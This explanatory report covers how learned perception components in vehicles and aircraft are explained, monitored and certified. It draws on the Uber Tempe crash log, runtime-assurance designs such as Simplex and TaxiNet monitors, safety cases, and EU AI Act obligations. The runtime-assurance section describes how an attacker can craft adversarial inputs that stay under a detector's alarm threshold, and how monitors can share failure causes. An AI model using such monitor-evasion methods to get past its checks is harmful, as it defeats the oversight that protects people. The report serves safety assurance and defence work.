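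Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked British controllers to watch two programs direct simulated traffic. Neither program was a learned component, but the findings on displays may also apply to learned components. Circles marked the other aircraft each program had taken into account. The controllers could tell from these that one program was too cautious, because it had reacted to a faster aircraft catching up at only 12 knots. The second program also showed its complete plans, which the controllers found useful but hard to take in. However clear a program's display was, they trusted the program only if they thought it controlled traffic competently. The study is small and preliminary.

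The circles and boxes show what a program has detected, in terms the operator already uses, so the operator can check it against the radar screen or the road. They don't explain how the program weighed its inputs. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study with 32 professional pilots, starts from a similar criticism of existing systems, many of which give a finished recommendation and don't address the rest of the decision.

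Training might also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found promising results when people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right. Operators of safety-critical systems rarely get such feedback on failures, because failures are rare, but a simulator could show them many in an afternoon. Experience alone may make matters worse, since Zhang, in a doctoral thesis on AI decision support, found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI after repeated use.

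### Certifiers

A certifier has to decide whether the evidence justifies approving a component for its declared conditions. Test scores aren't enough to decide this if a camera relies on poles to recognize road signs and every sign in the test set has one. A certifier who learned that the camera relied on poles could refuse approval, ask for tests on wall-mounted signs, or exclude towns that use such signs from the approval.

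In the documented case of the biased pneumonia model, an explanation exposed such a cue. The heat map failed to help clinicians, but it did show that the model was using bone. A clinician with one patient could easily dismiss a bright patch on a rib, but an engineer with several hundred heat maps would have a better chance of noticing that bone is repeatedly highlighted in older patients. The engineer could then check whether the model's pneumonia predictions jump at age 80.

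However, that experiment included no engineers or certifiers, and the researchers knew about the bias because they had put it there. Public examples of a certifier rejecting a real product because of a heat map are hard to find. The case for giving certifiers explanations therefore depends more on reasoning than on a track record.

When a model's inputs are named quantities, certifiers can examine the whole model instead of one case at a time. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* suggests checking whether features such as age or race disproportionately influence outcomes, and comparing the main influences on correct predictions with those on wrong ones, though these may overlap. A network that takes camera images has no input called "pole", so the certifier would first have to find out how the network represents one.

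*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* sees more value in explanations for users. It accepts that explanations may not reliably reveal misleading cues, but argues that people also rely on human experts whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgments. Its main evidence is the experiment with radiologists, who became more accurate but also accepted more wrong outputs. Unreliable explanations seem easier to justify for certifiers, who have time to follow up a false lead with another test, than for drivers, who have to act at once.

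### Investigators and the Tempe crash

An investigator has to establish what caused an accident and what would prevent another one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report 20 months later. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators built from the car's recorded data:

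| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
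| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car detected the pedestrian in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and predicted her path afresh. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. Researchers later exploited a similar weakness in another system by briefly relabelling a car as a motorcycle, which made the tracker lose track of it.

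The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait for one second in emergencies, because the company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

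By a rough calculation from the recorded data, the car could have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path when it labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. At 44.6 mph, braking within the software's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to the company, the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

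The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down towards a phone for long periods, and an explanation on the dashboard doesn't help an operator who isn't looking at it. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, which no analysis of the perception software could have revealed.

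### Would an explanation have served better than the log?

A heat map or its lidar equivalent might have shown which reflections made the software label the pedestrian "bicycle" rather than "other". Engineers could have used that to improve the classifier. The map would not have shown that a change of label erased the pedestrian's tracking history, or that the software waited one second before acting. Those were design decisions, and investigators found them by combining the recorded data with the company's account of how the system worked.

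Another advantage of a log is that the car records it as events happen. Someone has to calculate a heat map afterwards, with a method that may not be faithful to the model, and in a crash investigation the maker has an interest in the result. That interest can affect logs too. In Tempe, Uber supplied the data and played back the sensor recordings at the investigators' request.

The log was informative partly because the software worked in separate stages and recorded a readable label at each step. A newer driving model may turn camera images directly into a path without labelling anything a bicycle, and its log might show only that the car kept driving. Investigators would need the original sensor data and the exact version of the model to rerun the scene with the bicycle removed or the street lights brighter and see whether the car still failed to brake. Raw sensor data might also reveal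 a deliberate attack that would look like an ordinary perception error in a list of labels.

Explanation methods also need those recordings, since nobody can explain an output without the input and the model that produced it. Investigators therefore have the best-supported need of the three groups, and they first need a good record. One test-car crash can't show how often a log will be enough, but an explanation can be calculated years after a crash only if the maker has kept the data and the model, and nobody can recreate a missing recording.

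## Can a system be shown safe without explaining or hardening the model?

A maker who can't explain a learned component or make it resist attacks can still try to make its errors harmless. In runtime assurance, engineers treat the component as untrusted and add simpler, trusted equipment that checks it during operation and can override it. If this works, nobody has to know why the component made a mistake, or whether an attacker caused it.

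### How runtime assurance works

The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the late 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the vehicle. If a monitor detects that the vehicle is about to breach a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a backup controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The backup can be crude because it only has to keep the vehicle safe, not complete the journey.

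ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) applies this design mainly to uncrewed aircraft. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses it. In one of the standard's examples, based on a system in US Air Force F-16s, the untrusted part is the pilot rather than software. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, steers clear and then returns control.

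The standard requires an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the backup takes over. Suppose an aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of a taxiway's centre line and is drifting sideways at half a metre per second. The monitor needs one second to detect the drift and switch to the backup, and braking to a stop takes another four seconds. The aircraft drifts 0.5 metres before braking starts and about 1 metre while it slows down, so the backup has to take over at 6.5 metres or earlier. A lower threshold would be safer but cause more needless stops.

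The designer also has to work out where the arrangement works at all:

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

The first bracket contains every situation in which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe, and the second contains every situation in which at least one monitor can detect trouble. The aircraft may use the learned component only in situations that belong to both.

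In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the revision of that standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level that the learned component's task would otherwise require. A maker using runtime assurance therefore needs no less evidence, but the evidence is about parts that engineers can specify and trace.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

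Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the avionics company Collins Aerospace surrounded such a network with monitors. One estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, another finds the centre line with conventional image processing, and a third adds up measured accelerations. Depending on the estimates, the system continues normally, slows the aircraft or stops it.

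The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured a different kind of monitor, which looks inside TaxiNet. They extracted rules that link certain patterns of neuron activity to large errors. When an image matches one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and after several failures in a row it aborts. The team tried this on 11,108 images from Boeing, sorting the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. Their published counts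 give this result:

| | Heading correct | Heading wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image passed the check | 6,935 | 2,190 |
| Image failed the check | 840 | 1,143 |

Accuracy rose from 70% on all images to 76% on those that passed the check. But the check rejected only about a third of the wrong headings, along with 840 correct ones.

A wrong heading estimate doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because the next image may correct it. To find out how often errors add up, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. For instance, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network reports "straight" with a probability of 67.5% and "left" with 30.4%. A program then followed every possible sequence of estimates, steering commands and movements. In this analysis, the check lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

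This calculation assumes that future images resemble the test images and that each is independent of the others. Under these assumptions, three images in a row would fail the check only 0.6% of the time. In fog, one failure makes the next more likely, and under attack neither assumption holds.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check whether an image resembles the training data. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on the same images as the main network, so it tends to rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the backup takes over.

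In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested a runtime monitor with a fallback on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose neural network was trained only on clear mornings. In one demonstration, the unmonitored aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs when it started to rain. The team then added an autoencoder as the monitor, with braking as the fallback, and used 100 runs to set the threshold. With the accepted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway in 900 test runs, and more than 80% of the stops prevented a failure.

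They also proved a guarantee:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{|A|+1} - \mathrm{TV}$$

Here ε is the accepted rate of missed warnings, and |*A*| is the number of calibration runs in which the camera system failed. TV measures, from 0 to 1, how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. With an ε of 5% and 99 failed runs, the aircraft stays safe with a probability of at least 94% if TV is 0. An attacker who causes a new kind of failure can push TV towards 1, which makes the guarantee worthless.

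Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, explain a more basic limit. A camera image contains too many numbers for most statistical tests, so detectors usually examine a compressed summary. An unusual summary is evidence of an unusual image, but an unusual image can have an ordinary summary. An attacker can search for one:

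$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

An attacker who knows the detector can run the usual search for an adversarial example with one added condition, that the detector's score *a* stays below its alarm threshold τ. Researchers have broken ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, so good results in simulated rain are weak evidence that a detector would catch such an attack.

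Even without an attacker, a detector can be designed to catch the wrong errors. A small error in the estimated position matters much more near the edge of a runway than in the middle. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compared two ways of labelling TaxiNet's failures, by the size of the network's error and by whether the aircraft would end up off the runway. Labels based on error size were too optimistic in some areas.

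A stricter monitor assumes that the camera system may be arbitrarily wrong, as it could be under attack. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives such a monitor for TaxiNet. It permits only sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft on the taxiway whatever its true position. This is possible because the estimates determine the steering commands, which determine where the aircraft goes. But the method needs a known starting position and an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and it blocks more behaviour than a monitor that can measure the true position.

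### Redundant sensors and hard limits

An attacker who fools a camera has not necessarily fooled GPS. Suppose each gives a wrong position on one trip in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on one trip in a million. But if 1% of the camera's failures have a cause that also makes GPS wrong, both are wrong about eleven times as often, and an attacker will look for such a cause.

Designers can easily give monitors a shared cause of failure by accident. In Cofer's design, a false line painted on the taxiway might cause errors in both the network and the monitor that uses conventional image processing. GPS should reveal the error, but the design also uses that monitor's estimate to correct the GPS position. The accelerometer-based monitor takes its starting point from one of the other two, so the error could spread to all three.

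An attacker may also want to set off the monitor so that the system's cautious reaction causes the harm. The laser attack that made a small self-driving vehicle stop for a nonexistent wall worked this way. A delivery robot that stops on a pavement is a nuisance, but a car that stops in the fast lane can cause a crash.

Limits on speed or force don't depend on recognising objects, so a misleading image can't remove them. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts both its braking distance and its energy in a collision to a quarter. A robot arm with a weak enough motor can't crush a hand, whatever its camera detects. The limit has to suit every situation, though. A slow, weak arm can still injure someone if it is holding a knife, and a maximum dose on an infusion pump prevents an overdose but not a dangerously small dose.

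### When there is no safe backup

Braking to a stop is a good backup for a taxiing aircraft until it reaches an active runway, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop. Cima and colleagues think finding a safe state may be the hardest part of the approach.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that lands when its camera system fails. The drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road. A version that planned its landing only after the failure came down in the unsafe strip. The team's version first slowed down, and crossed only after finding a path from which it could still reach safe ground. A backup can therefore restrict normal operation, because the vehicle must avoid situations where the backup wouldn't keep it safe.

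*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance, so the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This helps when no simple backup exists, but the checks still need correct information about where the aircraft are.

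The monitor can be as hard to build as the component it checks. A monitor can detect that a road-sign camera has missed a stop sign only if it has another source of information about the sign. A map can provide this for permanent signs, but the car would need a second sign reader for temporary ones at roadworks. Cima and colleagues add that switching between controllers can create new failures, and that even a perfect monitor only detects the learned component's failures and doesn't make the component work. They conclude that monitoring is not a general substitute for guarantees about the component. Daedalean builds learned components for aircraft and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the stop-sign example supports it.

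*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats runtime assurance as a complement to testing and verification. Engineers need tests to learn which failures a monitor should detect and where to set its thresholds.

### Arguing that the whole system is safe

A maker who combines a fallible camera with a map, a monitor and a speed limit has to show that together they are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that the car will stop at stop signs in its declared operating conditions. An invented fragment might break this down as follows:

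| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The camera finds stop signs in all declared conditions | Error rates on new photographs, by country, weather and type of mounting | Many more misses on wall-mounted signs |
| The map supplies signs that the camera misses | Test drives with the camera covered | Signs too recent for the map |
| An attacker can't defeat both at once | Attacks by outsiders on the complete car | A sticker that works while someone jams GPS |

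The argument is the reasoning that connects the rows to the main claim. In this case, it says that the car misses a sign only if the camera and the map both fail, and that such joint failures are rare enough. A critic could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument because the two failures are not independent. Temporary signs at roadworks are often missing from the map and may also look unusual to the camera.

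*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. They can require less of it if a conventional component provides redundancy. They then translate those safety requirements into requirements for the model, and document the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of documentation.

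Translating safety requirements into model requirements needs particular care. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a rule that each box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A model that draws no box around a pedestrian doesn't break this rule, so the maker needs another requirement for missed pedestrians.

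AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements for the whole system are right. UL 4600 covers the whole product. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says it applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It gives criteria for judging a safety case, but The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* says it sets no pass mark for safety. It also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case still holds once the product is in use. For the sign camera, one indicator could be how often cars pass a mapped stop sign that the camera didn't report. If the case assumes one miss in 1,000 and the fleet records one in 100, the maker has to revise the case or the car.

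### Does a safety case only confirm what its author believes?

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The maker wants to sell the product and sets out to argue that it is safe, so it gives less attention to evidence that the product is unsafe. The thirteen defences illustrate this danger, since they survived their developers' tests but not those of outsiders.

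Defenders of safety cases can reply that a checklist doesn't remove this bias. An engineer who wants a product to pass can choose easy tests for a checklist too, and a checklist doesn't have to explain why passing them makes the product safe. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing, so others can challenge it. AMLAS requires makers to state their assumptions and uncertainties, and field measurements can later prove them wrong. This is a good reply if someone other than the maker has the access, time and incentive to look for counter-evidence. Otherwise, a well-written case may only be more persuasive than a checklist.

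### What attack tests and explanations add

Adversarial tests are one of the best sources of counter-evidence in a safety case. Testers should attack the whole system, including the monitor and the supposedly independent sensors, because a robust camera doesn't help if an attacker can disable the map.

Explanations mainly help reviewers find counter-evidence. If a heat map suggests that a camera relies on poles to recognize signs, a reviewer can ask the maker to add the error rate on wall-mounted signs to the safety case.

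Analysing the whole system can in turn show which errors adversarial tests should target. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* identifies which wrong estimates from TaxiNet the system can tolerate. When the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing sharply right, the system can tolerate the network mistaking the aircraft's position for central or its heading for straight, but not both at once. Testers should therefore look for images that cause both errors together, and the maker can concentrate on hardening the network against those images.

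## What does the EU AI Act require?

Whether a maker must run such tests depends partly on where it wants to sell the product. The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that people's physical safety depends on. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

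The amended Act mentions adversarial examples and requires makers to help users interpret a system's output, but it sets no pass mark or frequency for attack tests. These requirements don't apply directly to cars, aircraft or factory robots. For the systems they cover, they take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What makers have to do about attacks

*Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Makers may achieve this with backups, so the monitors and redundant sensors used in runtime assurance can count towards compliance.

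High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to AI-specific attacks. The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information.

The Act doesn't set a pass mark for any of this. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9, on risk management, requires makers to test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. The maker of a camera system for traffic lights could decide that 60% robust accuracy against faint pixel changes is enough. An authority that disagreed would have to argue that 60% isn't "appropriate".

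The authority would have some support for that argument, because makers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. Researchers know that defences often survive a standard attack but fail against one designed for them, so a maker that tried only the standard attack would have a weak case. But the state of the art is poor, and a duty tied to it can't require much more than current methods achieve.

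The Act doesn't say how often makers must repeat attack tests. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a system, but discovering a new attack doesn't modify the system, even if it makes earlier test results worthless. The maker must keep its risk management up to date and monitor the product after sale, which should include following research on attacks, but it decides when to test again.

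### Robustness and cybersecurity in the Act

In machine learning, robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks, known as adversarial robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the Act uses "robustness" only for unintentional causes of failure and treats deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. The Act therefore covers adversarial robustness mostly under cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had put resistance to attacks under technical robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity when drafting the Act, although one of the Act's recitals (non-binding explanations that precede the articles) still follows the older usage.

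The legal distinction between cybersecurity and robustness problems depends on intent, which a camera can't detect and an investigator may never learn. Suppose a traffic-light camera misses a pedestrian because of the pattern on their umbrella. This is a cybersecurity problem if the pedestrian chose the pattern to fool cameras, and a robustness problem if they just liked it.

This matters because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, because makers have less control over strangers than over their own errors. That reading is plausible, but it would give makers the weaker duty for the failures that ordinary testing is worst at finding. The article also requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions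 only technical ones for cybersecurity, so a maker could argue that it doesn't have to employ a team to attack its own systems.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. The 2026 amendments repeat a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that complies with that law also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this holds only to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. This limit matters because a grid controller can have encrypted updates and strong passwords and still respond wrongly to a carefully altered sensor reading. If authorities accepted a general security declaration without checking that it covered adversarial examples, makers could skip attack tests.

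Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the system with a conventional program in place of the AI model. A stolen password would still work, so that vulnerability isn't specific to AI. An umbrella pattern that exploits a quirk of the model would probably stop working.

They also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research on attacks concerns models. In their reading, makers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining the results is the hard part because the components' failures may share a cause.

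Even how to measure robustness is unsettled. Researchers often use the drop in accuracy under attack. If one network falls from 95% to 70% and another from 57% to 35%, the second counts as more robust because it drops 22 points rather than 25, even though it is wrong far more often with or without an attack. The Act also requires "consistent" performance but doesn't define the term. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation over time might qualify, but a network's performance can vary little and still be poor.

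### Explanations for the people who use a system

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. A hospital could learn from the instructions that a model does worse on images from older X-ray machines.

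The duty to explain individual outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A maker whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe, but the maker would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, which is harder with a power grid than with a lift. The maker must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

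Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. That seems sensible, because explanations have improved operators' decisions only slightly on average, and simple displays of what a system has detected may be more useful than heat maps. But neither article sets a minimum standard for how accurately an explanation must reflect the way the system works, so a maker could supply plausible heat maps from a method that fails the randomisation check, and an assessor would have no specific rule for rejecting them.

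Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure (point 2). A briefing by the law firm Steptoe confirms that people can't use it for decisions based on safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A patient injured by an AI-controlled infusion pump can't use it either, because medical devices come under Annex I.

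These gaps probably matter less than they seem to, because the right was designed for decisions such as refusing someone a loan. It entitles people to learn the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. After a blackout or an overdose, investigators need logs, recorded inputs and the exact version of the model, which an explanation to the affected person wouldn't supply.

### Which physical systems does the Act cover?

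An AI system can be high-risk because of how people use it or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the main utilities. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

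Annex I lists EU product laws. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, to be high-risk under Annex I, a system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. Since July 2026, an outside assessment no longer counts if it concerns only risks that don't affect health or safety, such as some radio interference.

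The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. New paragraphs exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance, performance or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

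Annex I covers lifts. An AI system that predicts which floor the next passenger will call from isn't a safety component, because a wrong guess only makes people wait longer. A system that detects whether the doorway is clear is a safety component, even if the maker advertises it as a way to shorten waiting times. The test of what happens when a system fails should prevent most attempts to avoid the rules by relabelling products. Such attempts could otherwise have worked, because the recitals emphasise that the maker determines a system's intended purpose.

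The narrower definition therefore mainly excludes harmless systems. Disputes are more likely over systems that pose indirect dangers, such as one that predicts when a lift's brakes need replacing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give practical examples. A consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

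Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to every high-risk system. They apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, lifts and toys. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and other products with their own approval systems. For these, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to sector law, and the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes more detailed rules.

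The Omnibus moved machinery, including factory robots, from Section A to Section B to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to that regulation, reflecting those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. It has more leeway for aviation, where it only has to take the Act's requirements into account and the amendment sets no deadline.

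| Example | Place in the Act | Do Articles 13–15 apply directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety component of a power grid or traffic-light network | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of an infusion pump | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Annex I, Section B | No, but matching rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Sign-reading camera in a car | Annex I, Section B | No |
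| Aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera | Annex I, Section B | No |

The camera that controls a traffic light can thus fall under Article 15 while the camera in a car that stops at the light does not, although an attacker could use much the same methods on both. The rules for vehicles determine whether the car's camera gets comparable protection.

Even for products in Section A, the requirements could shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers may follow a product law instead of parts of the AI Act because the product law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. So a medical-device rule that covers ordinary software security but not adversarial examples should not replace Article 15's requirement to protect against attacks.

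### Who checks compliance?

Makers of safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance with the Act. Under the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the maker checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process, and no outside body has to approve the result. The Commission may later require an outside assessment, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

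For Section A products, the assessment under the product law also covers the AI requirements. This assessment often involves a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. Some product laws let a maker avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a presumption of legal compliance. A maker with a high-risk AI system may do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

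The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets a notified body examine the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if it finds the maker's inadequate. The body can also access the trained model and its parameters, but only when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Testers need this access to run white-box attacks, and it also makes explanations harder to rig.

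The notified body also audits the maker's quality management periodically and may test the system again during an audit. Under Article 44, its certificates for Annex I systems last at most five years before a reassessment. These checks are the closest the Act comes to regular testing, but no rule requires them to include new attacks. A self-assessed grid component gets neither check, though its failure could affect far more people than a faulty lift.

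After a product goes on sale, national authorities supervise it. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but made exceptions for Annex I products and critical infrastructure. National authorities therefore still supervise a medical device that contains a language model.

### The draft standards

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn words such as "appropriate" into something a maker can measure. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by 30 April 2025. More than a year later, most were still drafts. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their status on 10 July 2026:

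| Draft | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1: logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation over, comments under review |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

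A separate standard on quality management was further ahead. National members had approved it, and Danish Standards expected it to appear that summer. Even after publication, a standard gives a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The cybersecurity draft matters most for adversarial testing because the Act treats adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity issue. The risk management standard should help makers decide which attacks to consider and how much risk may remain. The logging standard covers the records investigators need. None of the drafts on the Danish list has robustness in its title, although Article 15 requires robustness alongside accuracy and cybersecurity.

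Others have proposed ways to check compliance in the meantime. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into a list of controls and tests. For Article 15, these include stress tests, deliberately introduced faults, monitoring for changes in the data, and backup components. For attacks, the check is whether the maker has carried out adversarial testing. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, similarly includes a yes-or-no question on whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness tests.

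Such checks would catch a maker that had tested nothing, but they wouldn't show whether the attacks used in testing were weak or strong. The developers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke could have passed them. If the final cybersecurity standard requires only testing, it will have the same weakness.

### Was the delay justified?

The Omnibus postponed the start date of the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament, the aim was to have the necessary standards and support measures in place first.

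The case for waiting is mainly practical. According to the Omnibus's recitals, neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A maker might have paid for months of tests and then found that the eventual standard required different ones. Without harmonised standards, makers that could normally avoid a notified body would also have needed one, and few had been designated for AI.

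The changes also had broader economic motives. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* links them to weak business investment in Europe and cites a European Investment Bank report in which 62% of EU firms named regulatory fragmentation and compliance friction as major barriers. That figure covers regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of what Article 15 would have cost.

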